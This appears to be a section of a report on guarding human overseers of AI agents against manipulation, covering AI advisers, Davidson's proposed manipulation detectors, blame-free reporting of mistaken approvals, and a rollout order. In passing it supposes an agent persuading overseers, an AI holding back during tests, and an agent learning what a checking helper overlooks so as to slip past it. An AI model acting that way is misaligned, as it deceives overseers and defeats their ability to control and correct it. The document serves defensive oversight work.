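Writing down a view beforehand may not be enough to stop a persuasive agent, since participants in Anthropic's trial often gave up views they already held. People may hold a written view more firmly, but nobody seems to have tested this with overseers. Even if they don't, the written views will show how often the agent changes people's minds, and in which direction.

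### Help from another AI

An AI adviser can correct some errors of judgement and make others worse. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions. One group had no AI help, a second could choose to consult a chatbot, a third had to consult it, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

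The table compares people who had no help with those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot. Larger numbers mean the irrelevant detail had more influence.

| Irrelevant detail | Effect without AI | Effect with direct advice |
|---|---|---|
| A large non-refundable payment for a worse meeting room | 29 points | 16 points |
| One unlucky trip on the more reliable taxi route | 32 points | 10 points |
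| An obviously poor magazine offer beside a similar, better one | 10 points | 30 points |

In the magazine example, the chatbot identified the poor offer as a decoy meant to make the expensive subscription look good, but still recommended that subscription. An overseer could face a similar choice between read-only access to a database, full access with logging, and full access without it. The unlogged option makes logged access look cautious, even if the task only needs read-only access. An AI adviser might make the same mistake for every overseer who consulted it.

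Reflective questions made people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, but they didn't reliably reduce any of the other biases BIT tested. This weakens the case for asking overseers what evidence would change their minds, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, though BIT did not test that question on overseers.

The benefits of AI advice also didn't carry over to similar decisions made without it. All these results are uncertain because 94% of people without AI help finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these differences in completion rates could have reversed some of the effects.

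Tom Davidson proposed a more ambitious use of AI in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). In a secure test environment, developers would train one AI to convince people of statements they already know to be true or false. A second AI would identify the first AI's manipulative techniques and describe them in terms that people could check. Developers would then teach overseers to recognise those techniques and train small detector AIs to flag them in everyday work.

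Davidson acknowledged several problems. A technique might appear only in a particular job, and an AI might hold back during the tests. A detector that looks for manipulative wording would also miss an agent that leaves out inconvenient facts. The discoveries could leak before anyone had a defence, and experiments on people would take time. Davidson also doubted that the method would work against AI far more intelligent than people.

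Teaching people to recognise tricks had only small effects in the phishing trials, which is another reason for caution. The detectors might therefore be more useful than the lessons, but their flags would need careful interpretation. Suppose one claim in 100 is false, and a certain style of argument is three times as common in false claims as in true ones. A claim argued in that style still has only about a 3% chance of being false, so the flag would be a reason to check the claim but not to reject it.

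The main objection to any AI helper is that it may share the agent's faults, especially if it runs on the same model or reads only the agent's summary. The helper could also unduly influence overseers who trust it.

An organisation can reduce these risks by giving the helper the original records and having it point out discrepancies without recommending a decision. The organisation should also run tests in which the helper is wrong. Suppose overseers approve 20% of bad requests when working alone, 8% when the helper is right and 50% when it is wrong. The helper reduces mistaken approvals only if it is right about more than 71% of bad requests. An agent that learned what the helper overlooks could lower its accuracy below that level, so people should keep checking a random sample of the helper's work.

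### Reporting a mistaken approval

*Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found that fraud victims often felt shame and blamed themselves. Fear of judgement made them reluctant to tell anyone and often delayed their search for help. Much of the evidence on this reluctance comes from interviews, which are better at showing why victims stay silent than how many do.

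An overseer who approves a fraudulent request may stay silent for fear of punishment, and the delay can make a recoverable mistake permanent. Prompt reporting may leave time to stop a payment that is still in its waiting period, or to revoke an agent's new permissions before the agent uses them. Fear of punishment also strengthens any manipulation that relies on the victim's own wrongdoing, as in Stajano and Wilson's dishonesty principle.

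Reporting can be quick and take little staff time. In the first Zurich trial, about 10% of reports of a test email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, and between 30% and 40% within half an hour. Employees who received confirmation that they had reported a malicious email later reported more. Software handled most of the reports, so a person had to examine only about 1.5 a day from more than 21,000 employees.

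People were much worse at reporting their own mistakes. Only 6% of those who fell for a test email and saw no lesson reported it immediately. Many probably hadn't realised their mistake, so a promise not to punish them would not have been enough. The approval software could help by showing overseers the outcome of their earlier decisions, such as a payment that went to an unfamiliar account.

The best argument for penalties comes from the second Zurich trial, in which threatening emails reduced repeat failures. But a penalty that prevents some mistakes can still raise the total cost if it discourages reporting. Suppose overseers make 100 wrong approvals a year, each costing £1,000 if they report it promptly and £10,000 if they don't. With no penalty, they report 60%, and the total cost is £460,000. If a penalty cuts the mistakes to 90 but reporting falls to 30%, the cost rises to £657,000.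 In this example, the penalty saves money only if overseers still report more than 54% of their mistakes.

A good system would put a report button beside every past approval. Pressing it would pause or reverse the action where possible and alert someone other than the overseer's manager, without going through the agent. Overseers should be promised no penalty for honest mistakes, including those made after skipping a check, though the promise need not cover anyone who knowingly helps an agent get around the rules.

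### An order for adopting these measures

Independent channels, protected decision records and waiting periods should come first, because they can stop a bad request even when the overseer believes it. No trial has compared all the other measures, so their order below is a judgement based on their cost and the evidence for them.

1. Measure how many plainly worded seeded cases overseers miss, so that there is a baseline for judging later changes.
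2. Introduce blame-free reporting. It costs little, and the reports will show which tactics overseers actually meet.
3. Limit the workload and add accurate warnings to individual requests. Overseers need enough time to use the other protections.
4. Require second approvals for the most costly actions, with the second overseer working from different evidence.
5. Send short warnings about specific tactics, using recent reports as examples, and repeat them at least every three months.
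6. Add an AI helper last. It needs the most testing, and it could introduce errors that every overseer shares.

Where possible, the organisation should first introduce each measure in a randomly chosen half of its teams. Otherwise it may credit the measure with an improvement that came from easier requests or practice with the tests.

The organisation should retest about a month after each change, and test training again after three to six months, when its effect may have faded. It should also retest when a developer replaces the agent's model, when the agent gains new permissions, or when the queue grows substantially. If a measure still makes no difference in a test large enough to detect a useful improvement, the organisation should drop it so that overseers can spend the time checking requests.
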